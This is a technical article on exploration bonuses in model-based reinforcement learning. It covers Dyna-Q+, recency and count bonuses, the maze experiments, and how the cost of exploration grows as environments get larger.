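# Exploration bonuses in model-based reinforcement learning and how they fail in large environments

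## Exploration bonuses and learned models: the background

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Nobody shows it the right action, so what it learns depends on what it tries. An exploration bonus is extra reward that the agent's own algorithm gives it for trying something new, uncertain or long neglected. Such bonuses fit especially well with model-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent also learns to predict its environment and can therefore plan a route to whatever brings the bonus. The combination works well in a small maze, but most of the difficulties appear as the environment grows.

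### A maze and a table of values

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, uses a maze of 47 squares. Each square is a state, meaning the situation the agent is in. Every state has four actions (up, down, left and right). An action moves the agent one square unless a wall blocks it, in which case the agent stays where it is. Each combination of a state and an action is a state-action pair, so the maze has 188 pairs. The agent receives a reward of 1 for the step into the goal and 0 for every other step. After reaching the goal, it returns to the start and a new episode begins.

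The agent tries to maximise the sum of its future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A reward that arrives on the k-th step from now is multiplied by γ^(k−1), where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, as in the maze, and a goal 14 steps away, the first step of the shortest route is worth 0.95^13, or about 0.51, of the goal's reward. A detour is worth less because it delays the reward, so the agent learns to reach the goal quickly even though the reward itself doesn't depend on speed.

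Q(s,a) stands for the agent's estimate of this discounted sum if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps one such number for every state-action pair and corrects it after each step:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the agent's new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one. The step size α, which is 0.1 in the maze, sets the fraction of this difference that each update adds to the old estimate.

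Suppose every estimate starts at zero. When the agent first reaches the goal by chance, the estimate for the last state-action pair on its path rises to 0.1 and nothing else changes. On the second visit, the estimate for the pair before it rises to 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.1, or 0.0095. Nonzero estimates therefore spread back towards the start by one step per episode.

### Why random exploration is slow

To find the best behaviour, a Q-learning agent must keep trying every state-action pair. The usual method is the ε-greedy rule, under which the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q. Before the first reward all the estimates are equal, so the agent moves at random. In Sutton and Barto's maze, the first episode took about 1,700 steps.

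Suppose an agent starts at one end of a 20-step corridor, with the reward at the other end, and chooses left or right by tossing a fair coin. The chance that it walks straight to the reward is (1/2)^20, or 1 in 1,048,576. That figure overstates the difficulty if a wrong step only moves the agent back by one, because it can still reach the reward after some wrong steps. If bumping into the near wall leaves it in place, it arrives after 420 steps on average. But if every step to the left returns the agent to the start, the average rises to about 2.1 million steps, and each step added to the corridor roughly doubles it.

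The ε-greedy rule can do worse than choosing each step by coin flip once the agent has learned to prefer a nearer reward. Suppose the agent has learned to go left for a small reward at the entrance. With ε = 0.1, it steps right with probability 0.05, and the chance of 20 such steps in a row is about 1 in 10^26.

*A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) describes the distinction Sebastian Thrun proposed in 1992 between undirected and directed exploration. Undirected exploration relies on chance alone, while directed exploration uses what the agent knows about its own experience, such as which state-action pairs it has seldom tried. The survey cites work from 1990 in which random exploration was enough for efficient learning as long as the number of states was small.

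### Adding a bonus to the reward

A bonus directs exploration by changing the reward itself. The vocabulary comes from psychology, as Latyshev and Panov (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, explain: people act from intrinsic motivation when they enjoy the activity for its own sake, and from extrinsic motivation when praise, money or fear of punishment drives them. In reinforcement learning, extrinsic reward is the reward that the environment gives for the task, such as the 1 at the maze's goal. Intrinsic reward is reward that the agent's own algorithm computes. An exploration bonus b(s,a) is an intrinsic reward meant to make the agent gather information, and the agent usually learns from the sum of the two:

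total reward = r + β b(s,a)

The weight β sets how much information is worth relative to task reward. Q-learning needs no change except that the total replaces r in the update. The bonus propagates back through the discounted values like any other reward, so the agent will cross familiar states to reach unfamiliar ones, which random actions almost never achieve. However, the bonus also means that the agent is solving a somewhat different problem from the one its designers set, a bias that Latyshev and Panov point out in their review.

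Most bonuses descend from three simple quantities. A count bonus shrinks as the number of visits N(s,a) rises, typically as

b(s,a) = 1 / √N(s,a)

which gives 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. A recency bonus grows instead with τ(s,a), the number of time steps since the agent last tried the pair:

b(s,a) = √τ(s,a)

Dyna-Q+, an algorithm for environments that may change, uses this one. A pair that the agent has left alone for 100 steps earns 10, and after 10,000 steps it earns 100, so β has to be small. The third kind, a prediction-error bonus, measures how far the agent's forecast ŝ′ of the next state missed the state s′ that actually followed:

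b = ‖s′ − ŝ′‖

These formulas make different assumptions about what the agent does not know. Counting suits an unchanging environment, where enough visits settle a question permanently. The recency bonus assumes that knowledge goes out of date, so it never disappears permanently. Prediction error does not require the agent to recognise states it has visited before, which will be important later, but it also rewards outcomes that nobody could predict, such as the roll of a die.

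### What a world model adds

The prediction-error bonus takes its forecast from a world model, the agent's learned predictor of the next state and reward. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) defines a model by the kind of access it allows. In the real maze, the agent must carry on from wherever its last action left it, but it can query a model about any state-action pair, in any order, as often as it likes. The simplest model is a table of counts, which estimates the probability of landing in s′ as the share of past attempts at (s,a) that ended there. If "right" worked nine times out of ten in some square, the table predicts success there with probability 0.9.

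A planning update applies the Q-learning correction to a simulated transition from the model instead of a real one. It requires computation but no new experience. Sutton and Barto compared agents that made 0, 5 or 50 planning updates after each real step in the maze. The agent without planning took about 25 episodes to reach its best performance, compared with about five for the agent with 5 updates and three for the agent with 50. Halfway through the second episode, the agent without planning had learned only the last step before the goal, while the agent with 50 updates had learned a sensible action for much of the maze, although it was still wandering near the start.

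Planning spreads a bonus through the agent's value estimates just as it spreads the reward at the goal. Suppose the agent knows a corridor of 20 states well, and the last state has a door with a high count bonus because the agent has tried it only once. Without planning, each trip down the corridor carries the bonus back by one state, so the agent needs about 20 trips before its values at the entrance reflect it. With planning, the agent replays the corridor in its model. If it picks at random among the roughly 40 known state-action pairs, it needs some 800 simulated steps. At 50 updates per real step, these take 16 real steps, which the agent can spend anywhere. If it instead works backwards from the values that have just changed, it needs only about 20 updates. Either way, the agent can then deliberately head for the door from the entrance without first making repeated trips down the corridor.

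### From tables to training in imagination

A table can represent only small environments because, as Moerland and colleagues note, its size grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state. Ten variables with ten possible values each give ten billion states. Larger problems therefore need function approximation, now mostly with neural networks, which generalize from one state to similar ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the design in which a controller trains inside a learned neural model to Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1990, and its first success at scale on images to David Ha and Schmidhuber in 2018.

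The Dreamer family of agents is the main modern example. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents the third version, DreamerV3. The agent stores its experience of the environment and uses batches of it to train a network called the world model. This network learns to compress each observation into a compact code, to predict the next code from the past codes and actions, and to predict the reward. Two other networks are the actor, which chooses actions, and the critic, which estimates the value of a state, much as Q does for a state-action pair. Starting from states in the stored experience, the actor and the world model generate imagined trajectories of 16 steps. The actor trains only on these trajectories, and the critic trains mostly on them. The critic's estimate stands in for all the reward after the last step.

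DreamerV3 has no exploration bonus. Its training objective includes a small term that favours randomness in the choice of actions, so its exploration is undirected in Thrun's sense. But a bonus is easy to add. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) built 24 intrinsic rewards into the Dreamer design. A separate module learns from stored experience how to score transitions, then scores the imagined ones. A second actor and critic, used for exploration, train on those scores. This is the neural counterpart of a planning update with a bonus, since the agent practises seeking novelty in imagination before it acts in the environment.

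The counterpart is imperfect. A planning update in a table changes only one entry, whereas changing one weight of a network shifts the estimates for many states. This lets the network generalise, but it also means that a state can stop looking novel because the agent has visited similar ones. Imagined trajectories also start from states the agent has really seen and stop after 16 steps, so a bonus further away influences the actor only through the critic, whose estimates may be poor where the agent has little experience.

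An agent with a world model can also learn without exploring its environment. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4, a later version, on recorded data from the video game Minecraft and had it practise entirely inside its model. It obtained diamonds, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without playing the game during training. Exploration bonuses are for cases where no suitable recording exists and the agent must collect its own experience.

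### What makes an environment large

In the simplest sense, a large environment is one with many state-action pairs. Backgammon has about 10^20 states. An agent that visited a million of them every second would need about three million years to see each one once, so a bonus that drives it to visit every state is of little use at that scale.

States may also never repeat exactly. Sutton and Barto note that there are more possible camera images than atoms in the universe, and that in many of the tasks they consider, almost every state is new to the agent. This can happen even to a robot in a single room. It has few situations to tell apart, but if the light flickers, its camera images may never match pixel for pixel. Its visit counts then never rise above one, and the count bonus is the same everywhere.

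Distance to the reward also makes exploration hard, even when there are few pairs. The 20-step corridor has only 40 pairs, but random exploration still fails there when errors send the agent back to the entrance. The distances in Minecraft are far longer. An experienced human needs about 20 minutes to obtain a diamond, which is 24,000 steps at the rate of play that Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues used. With DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, a reward that far away keeps about one part in 10^31 of its value, so the diamond itself cannot guide the first action. DreamerV3 still found diamonds, after around nine days of continuous play according to Scientific American (2025), but the task helped by rewarding a sequence of 12 items that leads to the diamond. When a task has no such intermediate rewards, a bonus has to supply them.

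Finally, an environment may contain more novelty than the agent can exhaust in its lifetime. In the maze, an agent can try all 188 pairs and then pursue the goal. Each Minecraft episode, however, takes place in a newly generated world without edges and lasts at most 36,000 steps. The agent can always find another hill it has not climbed, and if it gets enough of its reward from climbing new hills, it has no incentive to start digging.

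## The Dyna-Q+ bonus for long-untried actions

A world model can go out of date. If a passage opens where an agent has recorded a wall, the agent will keep planning a longer route around it, and extra planning will not reveal the mistake. Sutton described a remedy in 1990 in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*. His Dyna-Q+ agent receives a recency bonus for actions it has not tried for a long time, and it uses its model to plan routes to them.

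### The algorithm step by step

Dyna-Q+ builds on Dyna-Q, which combines Q-learning with planning updates from a table. On every time step, a Dyna-Q agent does the following:

1. It observes its state s and chooses an action a, normally the one with the highest Q(s,a).
2. It takes the action in the real environment and receives a reward r and a new state s′.
3. It corrects Q(s,a) with the Q-learning rule.
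4. It writes r and s′ into the model's entry for the pair (s,a), replacing whatever was there.
5. It makes n planning updates, each on a state-action pair that it picks at random from those it has tried before.

After the agent has tried all 188 state-action pairs in the maze, planning with n = 10 updates each pair about once every 19 real steps.

Storing one outcome per state-action pair is enough when an action always has the same effect. If a step sometimes fails, the agent needs a table of outcome counts, but estimates based on counts adapt slowly. If a passage was open on 100 attempts and then closes for good, the estimated chance of getting through is still 91% after ten failures. Harvey Mudd College's *Reinforcement Learning—HW 8 Solution* (2020), a set of answers to textbook exercises, suggests letting old counts decay exponentially so that recent outcomes weigh more.

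Dyna-Q+ makes two changes. The agent keeps a clock, τ(s,a), for every state-action pair, and its planning updates add the recency bonus to the stored reward:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + κ√τ(s,a) + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The bonus grows with the time since the agent last tried the action in the real environment, and a small constant κ sets its size. Simulating the action during planning does not reset this time, so the bonus remains. Sutton's 1990 version adds the bonus in all value updates, while the version in the standard textbook adds it only during planning.

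The other change lets the agent plan with actions it has never tried. Dyna-Q has no model entry for such an action, so it cannot simulate it. Until the agent tries the action, Dyna-Q+ assumes that it gives zero task reward and leaves the state unchanged, so the bonus is the only reason to try it.

Sutton's agents always took the action with the highest estimated value, without ε-greedy random choices. Any deliberate exploration by Dyna-Q+ therefore came from the bonus.

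### When an untried action becomes the best choice

The placeholder makes it possible to calculate when the agent will give in to curiosity. Suppose that the best known action in state s has value V. An untried action, according to the placeholder, returns the agent to s, where it can still take the best known action one step later. Planning updates therefore move the estimate for the untried action towards

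κ√τ + γV

The untried action overtakes the known one when this exceeds V, which means when

κ√τ > (1 − γ)V

The right-hand side is the price of wasting one step, since a one-step delay reduces V to γV. The agent experiments once the bonus covers that price. Solving for the waiting time gives

τ > ((1 − γ)V / κ)²

With γ = 0.95 and κ = 0.001, V is about 0.51 at the start of a 14-step route to a goal worth 1, and an untried action there becomes attractive after about 660 steps. Next to the goal, V is 1 and the wait is 2,500 steps. Doubling κ cuts either wait to a quarter. Before the agent has found any reward, V consists only of bonuses, so even a tiny κ steers it towards untried actions.

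Once the untried action has the highest value in s, its estimate starts to feed on itself. The simulated action leads back to s, where the best option is now the same action again. The estimate Q then settles where Q = κ√τ + γQ, which gives

Q = κ√τ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.95, the settled value is 20 times the bonus. After 1,000 steps, the bonus is about 0.032 and the settled value about 0.63. A goal reward of 1 that arrives on the tenth step has a discounted value of 0.95^9, also about 0.63, so the untried action now has about the same value as a goal ten steps away.

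| Steps since last tried | Bonus (κ = 0.001) | Settled value (γ = 0.95) | Equivalent goal reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.20 | about 32 steps away |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.63 | about 10 steps away |
| 2,500 | 0.050 | 1.00 | 1 step away |
| 10,000 | 0.100 | 2.00 | none: worth more than the goal |

The settled value matters most for an agent outside s. An agent in s will try the action as soon as the action's value exceeds V, while an agent five steps away compares its current prospects with 0.95^5, or 77%, of the value that has built up in s.

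The factor of 20 is an artefact, though. Simulated attempts do not reset the clock, so the agent can repeat the untried action forever in simulation and collect the same bonus every time, whereas the first real attempt resets τ to zero and the attraction starts to fade. The same inflation affects an action that the agent has already tried and found to end at a wall, since it also leaves the agent in place. It also affects any closed loop of neglected pairs, because a simulated agent can collect every bonus again on each lap. Dyna-Q+ therefore overvalues neglected regions compared with a single neglected step that leads straight back to well-used squares.

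Estimates also take time to settle. When an untried action is already the best in its state, each planning update closes a fraction α(1 − γ) of the remaining gap. With α = 0.1 that is 0.5%, so halving the gap takes about 139 updates. At one update per 19 real steps, that would be about 2,600 steps, and the bonus keeps growing in the meantime. The figures in the table are therefore targets that a real agent's estimates may approach late. More planning updates or a larger step size would bring the estimates closer to them.

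### Two simpler variants

An exercise in the textbook proposes leaving the bonus out of the value estimates altogether. The agent would learn Q from task reward alone and use the bonus only when it chooses an action, taking the one with the highest

Q(s,a) + κ√τ(s,a)

The variant changes little for an untried action in the agent's current state. If planning still includes the placeholder, the action's estimate is γV, and the agent tries it once κ√τ exceeds (1 − γ)V, as before. The variant also keeps the bonus out of the estimates, so a high Q always reflects task reward.

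The two rules differ most when the untried action is far away. For example, a side corridor might lead away from the goal to an untested door, and the agent might not have entered it for thousands of steps. Under the simpler rule, the bonus for entering the corridor eventually grows large enough that the agent takes one step in. It has neglected going on and turning back for about equally long, so their bonuses nearly cancel, and turning back has the higher task value. The agent may go deeper on later visits, as the times since it last tried each action diverge, but the values at the entrance never reflect the door's bonus. In Dyna-Q+, planning has already propagated that bonus back to the entrance, so the agent can head directly for the door.

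The other simplification keeps the bonus in the planning updates but plans only with state-action pairs the agent has already tried. Rezan (2025), in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation in Intrinsic Motivation Methods*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, compared this version with one that plans with all pairs. The agents moved down a binary tree, going left or right in each state, until the episode ended at the bottom. Every reward was zero, so only the exploration method could make a difference. Both agents used κ = 0.0008, a step size of 0.2, γ = 0.95 and five planning updates per step. Averaged over 30 runs, the agent that planned with all pairs covered the tree more efficiently.

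When planning covers only tried pairs, the bonus raises their estimates and leaves those of untried actions at zero. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate would then prefer actions it has already tried, which is the opposite of the bonus's purpose. Rezan therefore had this agent also take random actions, with a probability that started at 1 and was multiplied by 0.999 after each step until it reached 0.05. The other agent made no random choices. Because the agents differ in both planning and action choice, the experiment cannot show how much of the gap came from planning alone. It does show that the bonus can replace random exploration if planning includes actions the agent has never taken.

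Rezan's all-pairs version differs slightly from the textbook's. Rezan's agent draws from every state-action pair in the environment, including pairs in states it has never reached. Updates to pairs in unreached states achieve nothing at the time, because the model has no transitions into those states through which their values could spread. The textbook's agent considers untried actions only in states it has visited, so it needs to know which actions each of those states offers but doesn't need a list of undiscovered states.

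### The blocking and shortcut mazes

Sutton designed two experiments to test whether Dyna agents could cope with change. He compared Dyna-Q+ with Dyna-Q−, the same agent without the bonus, and with Dyna-AHC, an earlier design that stores action preferences separately from value estimates. All three made 10 planning updates per real step. The task was to walk from a start square to a goal square past a long barrier with an opening, and the agent returned to the start each time it reached the goal. Sutton plotted each agent's cumulative reward over time.

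In the blocking maze, a short path led around one end of the barrier. After 1,000 steps, Sutton closed it and opened a longer path at the other end, then ran the agents for another 2,000 steps. Over 50 runs, Dyna-AHC collected almost no reward after the change. Both Dyna-Q agents reliably found the new path after about 800 steps. Dyna-Q+ had also learned the original path significantly faster than the other two.

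The bonus was not essential for recovering from the blockage. The outdated model was too optimistic because it contained a path that no longer existed. Acting on such a model exposes the error, since the agent walks to the opening and fails to get through. The new outcome then replaces the old one in the model, and planning lowers the values that depended on the old outcome, so other actions become relatively more attractive.

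The shortcut maze reverses the situation, with only the long path open at first. After 3,000 steps, when all three agents had learned the long path, Sutton opened a shorter one without disturbing it. Only Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut. The other agents kept collecting reward at their old rate because nothing they experienced on the long path contradicted their models. Those models were too pessimistic, still recording a wall where there was now a gap, so the agents never planned a route that would check it.

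Random exploration is unlikely to reach the gap, which is many exploratory steps from the usual path. The bonus slowly raises the value of the neglected squares near the gap until the planned route runs through them. Once the agent has passed through the gap, its model includes the new transitions, and planning updates the values of other squares to reflect the shorter route.

Dyna-Q+ also started faster in both mazes, which needs a separate explanation because nothing had changed yet. According to Harvey Mudd College's answer, Dyna-Q probably settles on a mediocre path to the goal and then has only ε-greedy exploration to improve it, while the bonus keeps Dyna-Q+ searching. That explanation applies to the textbook's agents. Sutton's original Dyna-Q− took no random actions, so it was even less likely to leave a path that worked. The bonus also helps before the first reward, when the task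 values are all zero, because it makes Dyna-Q+ favor untried actions over repeated ones.

Rezan repeated both experiments with five planning updates per step and κ = 0.0008, and averaged the results over 100 runs. Dyna-Q+ again recovered from the blockage sooner than Dyna-Q, and Dyna-Q again never found the shortcut. Dyna-Q began with fully random actions, but the probability of a random action had fallen to about 0.05 by step 3,000, when the shortcut opened.

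The faster start, however, did not reappear in the shortcut maze. Rezan's Dyna-Q+ agent learned the long path more slowly than Dyna-Q and mastered it only around step 3,000. Part of the reason may be that Rezan's Dyna-Q explored heavily at the start, whereas Sutton's Dyna-Q− had no exploration method of its own. The measurements also differed. Sutton counted the reward that agents earned while learning. Rezan paused training every 25 steps and tested the agent on a separate episode of at most 100 steps, in which it always chose the actions with the highest estimated values. Because Dyna-Q+'s estimates include bonuses, they could lead it to a part of the maze it had long neglected instead of to the goal. Dyna-Q+'s advantage in an unchanging maze therefore depends on how well the other agent explores and on whether Dyna-Q+ needs to stop exploring.

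### What continual testing costs

In Sutton's shortcut maze experiment, Dyna-Q+ learned the long path first, but over the first 3,000 steps it earned reward at a slightly lower rate than Dyna-Q− because it kept leaving a good path to check for changes that had not happened. Sutton concluded that Dyna-Q+ would eventually do worse than Dyna-Q− in a static environment and far better in a changing one.

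The waiting-time formula gives a rough estimate of how many steps the agent spends retrying neglected actions. At the start of the 14-step route, with κ = 0.001, the agent retries an action that bumps into a wall about every 660 steps. That wastes only one step in 47 trips to the goal. But the agent also retries every other neglected action in the maze, and a trip to a distant one takes more than a single step. The total number of steps spent on retries grows with the size of the environment.

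Lowering κ reduces the time spent retrying old actions, but it also delays the discovery of real changes, because the waiting time is proportional to 1/κ². Rezan searched for the best value in each environment and chose 0.0008 for the two changing mazes and 0.00001 for a static one. The second value is 80 times smaller, which makes the wait 6,400 times longer. With γ = 0.95 and V = 0.5, the wait is 6.25 million steps, while the experiment lasted 15,000. In the static maze, the bonus could guide the agent to its first reward, but after that it had almost no influence wherever the goal was reasonably close. Dyna-Q+ outperformed Dyna-Q there, but the same setting would have been useless for noticing a shortcut.

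No single κ suits both cases, and the designer seldom knows in advance how often an environment will change. Sutton suggested that a second learning process might adjust κ to the amount of change the agent encounters. That process would face the same difficulty as the original agent, because it could measure change only in places the agent still visits.

Sutton also listed the limits of his experiments. The states and actions were few enough to store in tables, and the agents could explore the whole state space and observe their exact state. They chose what to simulate at random, the crudest form of what he called search control, and each task ended at a fixed goal. He attributed these limits to the experiments rather than to the Dyna architecture. That is fair for the architecture as a whole, since planning updates also work with neural networks. The recency bonus depends more closely on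 the table, because it requires tracking the time since each state-action pair was last tried and identifying that pair whenever it recurs.

### Why a square root

Dyna-Q+ gives a bonus to long-untried actions because the chance that their outcomes have changed grows with τ, the time since they were last tried. That argument alone would justify many formulas, such as a bonus proportional to τ or one that levels off. Sutton's paper doesn't derive the square root, but simple models of change show when it makes sense.

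Suppose that the true value of an action drifts up or down by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ on each step. The variances add, so after τ steps the total drift has standard deviation σ√τ. Adding a bonus of κ√τ then amounts to assuming that the action has improved by a fixed number of standard deviations, so the square root keeps the optimism proportional to the uncertainty.

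A barrier behaves differently because it is either there or not. Let it switch between present and absent with a small probability p on each step. If the agent found it present τ steps ago, the probability that it is now absent is

q = ½ [ 1 − (1 − 2p)^τ ]

While pτ is small, q is roughly pτ. The uncertainty about a yes-or-no fact has standard deviation √(q(1 − q)), which is then roughly √(pτ), so it grows with the square root of τ, as the bonus does. For larger τ, the uncertainty levels off. With p = 0.0001, the standard deviation is about 0.10 after 100 steps, 0.29 after 1,000, and 0.495 after 10,000, close to its maximum of 0.5. The bonus more than triples between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and continues to grow without limit, long after the uncertainty has stopped increasing noticeably.

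In *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control*, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996) aimed to put bonuses like Sutton's on such a statistical basis. In control theory, dual control refers to problems in which an action both steers a system and reveals something about it. The ideal Bayesian balance between the two is generally intractable, so they combined a statistical model of uncertainty about the world with an approximate way of turning it into exploratory behaviour. The approximation, called certainty equivalence, is to plan as if the current best estimates were true. They applied their approach to mazes with movable barriers and compared it with Sutton's Dyna system.

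In *Control of exploitation–exploration meta-parameter in reinforcement learning*, Ishii, Yoshida and Yoshimoto (2002) attribute their model's exploration to two features. The agent gradually forgets what it has learned about the environment's transitions, and it initially assumes that a barrier will probably disappear. An untested barrier therefore comes to look passable, and an ordinary plan for reaching the goal will eventually go through it.

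Ishii and colleagues use a similar mechanism themselves, and their smallest example is simple enough to calculate. In a grid of two by two squares, the goal is next to the start, but an invisible barrier may stand between them. The direct route takes one step and the detour takes three. The agent estimates the probability of a barrier as

P(barrier) = (n m + 1) / (n + 2)

where m is the share of its tests that found a barrier, with recent tests weighted more heavily, and n is the effective number of tests. Each test adds 1 to n. After each episode, the agent multiplies n by a forgetting coefficient k between 0 and 1, so old evidence fades and the estimate drifts back towards one half.

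Suppose that every test so far has found the barrier, n is 9 and k is 0.9. The estimated chance that the barrier is there starts at 10/11, or 0.91. If the agent then takes the detour every time, the estimate falls to 0.68 after 20 episodes and to 0.51 after 50. With γ = 0.95 and a goal worth 1, the detour is worth 0.95², or 0.9025. A direct attempt is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0.857 if it fails, because the agent must then take the detour one step late. The attempt has a higher expected value than the detour once the chance of an open path exceeds 0.316. That chance reaches 0.323 after 20 untested episodes, so the agent tries again then.

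The agent in this example has no explicit bonus. It explores because of its belief about the barrier and the value of finding a gap. If the detour were no longer than the direct route, the agent would never test the barrier, whereas a recency bonus would eventually make it do so. Ishii and colleagues' neutral starting assumption lets the belief drift only to one half. Dayan and Sejnowski's more optimistic assumption encourages the agent to try sooner, at the risk of more failed attempts.

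The calculation counts only the benefit of the next attempt. If the agent finds the path open, it can use it on every later trip, so an early test is more valuable than the example suggests. In *Exploring replay*, Antonov and Dayan (2025) object that Sutton's bonus does not reflect these later benefits of information. They also object that the value of every action eventually grows, which leads to excessive exploration.

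Their alternative is to plan over belief states, which combine the agent's position with its probability estimate for the barrier. In the planning tree, an attempt to cross has two branches. The agent either gets through and learns that the path is open, or stays where it is and learns that the barrier is there. The planner backs up values from both branches, so the value of trying depends on the chance of success and on how much closer to the goal success would bring the agent.

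Antonov and Dayan tested the idea in a simulated maze with three corridors of different lengths. An agent without any representation of uncertainty spent 2,000 moves in the maze while a barrier blocked a shorter corridor. When they removed the barrier, the agent kept to the longest corridor for another 2,000 moves, much like Dyna-Q− in Sutton's shortcut maze. Another agent represented the possibility that the barrier was gone. Its planning updates began at the barrier and worked back to its own position, and then it set off to check.

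On that occasion the barrier was still there. The agent corrected its estimate at the barrier, but the squares leading to it kept the high values they had gained from the possible shortcut. Updates of single actions did not carry the correction far enough back, so the agent favoured a neighbouring square whose value was now wrong. Updating a whole sequence of actions at once solved this. Dyna-Q+ can have the same problem. A failed test immediately resets the clock only for the action tried, and the inflated estimates on the approach remain until random planning updates reach them.

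Belief-state planning takes far more computation than adding κ√τ to a reward. The number of possible future beliefs grows exponentially with the planning horizon, so Antonov and Dayan cut the planning tree off after a few steps and hold the remaining uncertainty fixed beyond that point. Their agent is also given the location of a possible barrier in advance and has to work out only whether the barrier is there. Dyna-Q+ treats every action in the maze as one whose outcome may have changed, so it can find a shortcut that its designer didn't anticipate, but it must also check all the places where there is no shortcut.

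## How the cost of revisiting grows with the environment

Dyna-Q+ finds shortcuts by retrying actions it has not taken recently. In a small maze, these retries take a modest share of the agent's time, but each added state brings more actions to retry. The agent also needs more planning updates to propagate each bonus back to a state where it can affect a decision.

### How often the bonus sends the agent back

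The waiting-time formula for an untried action assumed that the agent was already in the right state, so that a test cost one step. Most neglected actions are somewhere else. Suppose that testing one takes a detour of m steps, including the way back, and that the agent's best known action is worth V. The detour delays the task reward by m steps and so reduces V to γ^m V. The test pays once the bonus covers the difference, which means when

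τ > ((1 − γ^m)V / κ)²

If a goal reward of 1 arrives on the tenth step and γ is 0.95, V is about 0.63. A two-step detour reduces this value by 0.061, and with κ = 0.001 the bonus reaches that level after about 3,800 steps without a test. In the textbook maze with 188 state-action pairs, one round of tests at two steps each takes 376 steps, or about 10% of the agent's time. With about 1,900 pairs, which is an open grid of roughly 22 by 22 squares, the tests would take all of it. In a still larger maze, the agent can't test every pair before its bonus exceeds the value lost to a detour, so it goes from one overdue test to the next and reaches the goal mainly when it happens to be on the way.

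This calculation gives every pair the same V and the same detour. It ignores that one trip can test several neighbouring actions and that pairs on the usual route need no detour, and these omissions make the estimate too high. On the other hand, it leaves out the inflated values that build up when a simulated agent collects the same bonus repeatedly, which send the real agent back sooner. It also ignores discounting on the way to the bonus, which over a 20-step detour reduces the bonus to 60% of its value and nearly triples the wait. The figure of 1,900 pairs is therefore accurate only to an order of magnitude.

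The growth with size does not depend on these details. If the agent spends a share f of its time on tests and there are N pairs, it can test each pair once every

τ = N m / f

steps. With f at 10% and m at 2, that is 20N steps. To hold the share at 10%, the designer has to shrink κ in proportion to 1/√N. In a maze with 100 times as many pairs, κ falls from 0.001 to 0.0001 and the interval between tests rises from 3,800 steps to 380,000. A change at a random moment then goes unnoticed for 190,000 steps on average.

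Replacing the square root with another formula would not shorten this delay if the rule still tested all pairs equally often, because it would test every other pair about once, on average, before returning to the same one. Detours also tend to lengthen as the maze grows. Doubling the width of a square maze quadruples the number of pairs and roughly doubles the typical detour, so the delay grows about eightfold.

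### Spreading bonuses through a larger model

Planning also slows down as the environment grows. A bonus moves back by one state only when a planning update falls on the state-action pair just before it. With N pairs and n random updates per real step, this takes about N/n real steps on average. At n = 10, that is 19 steps for 188 pairs, 1,880 for 18,800, and 100,000 for a million. In the maze with 18,800 pairs, a bonus 20 steps away therefore takes about 37,600 real steps to reach the agent, and with a step size of 0.1, only a tiny fraction of it arrives at first. Raising n in proportion to N keeps the delay from growing, but the computation per real step then grows with the maze.

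Prioritized sweeping, which Andrew Moore and Christopher Atkeson introduced in 1993, concentrates the updates where they will change something:

1. After each real step, the agent calculates how much an update would change the estimate for the pair it has just tried. If the change exceeds a small threshold, the pair enters a queue, with the size of the change as its priority.
2. The agent takes the pair with the highest priority from the queue and updates it.
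3. It looks up which other pairs lead to that pair's state and calculates how much the new value would change each of them. Those above the threshold join the queue.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the queue is empty or it has used up its n updates.

Prioritized sweeping therefore carries a surprising result back to the states that lead to it. On a grid world with 3,277 states, an agent using this method found the best policy after 28,000 real steps and about 1.0 million updates. Dyna with random updates needed 62,000 steps and 3.1 million updates, and Q-learning without a model needed 531,000 steps. All three agents assumed that any unvisited state was a goal, so the differences came from planning, not from how they explored.

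Count bonuses suit this method because a real step changes the bonus of only one pair. Recency bonuses fit less well because the bonuses of all the other pairs grow slightly on every step, but nothing the agent experiences puts those pairs in the queue. One remedy is to queue a pair whenever its bonus has risen by a fixed amount. With κ = 0.001 and an increment of 0.01, this happens after 100, 400 and 900 steps, and so on, for a total of ten times in the first 10,000 steps. Random planning at 10 updates per step would update each of 188 pairs about 530 times in that period.

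The third step of the procedure requires a list of the pairs that lead to each state. A table provides this list, but in an environment with continuous positions, the agent may never enter the same state twice. *Organizing Experience* (2018) replaces the list with samples from a learned model, which generates plausible predecessors of a state. The agent then adds these to its queue.

Prioritized sweeping can still waste updates on large value changes in places the agent has no reason to visit. Antonov and Dayan rank updates by how much they would improve the agent's behaviour from its current state. An update's priority is how much it improves the choice of action at the updated state, multiplied by the likelihood that the agent will get there. Planning stops when the best remaining update would improve behaviour by less than a set threshold. This keeps distant, irrelevant regions out of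 the calculation, but Antonov and Dayan acknowledge that working out the priorities itself takes a lot of computation.

### What theory guarantees in a fixed environment

Dyna-Q+ has no guarantee about how long it takes to learn, but several related algorithms do, as long as the environment has finitely many states and does not change. These algorithms are all optimistic, meaning that they treat anything unknown as if it were good.

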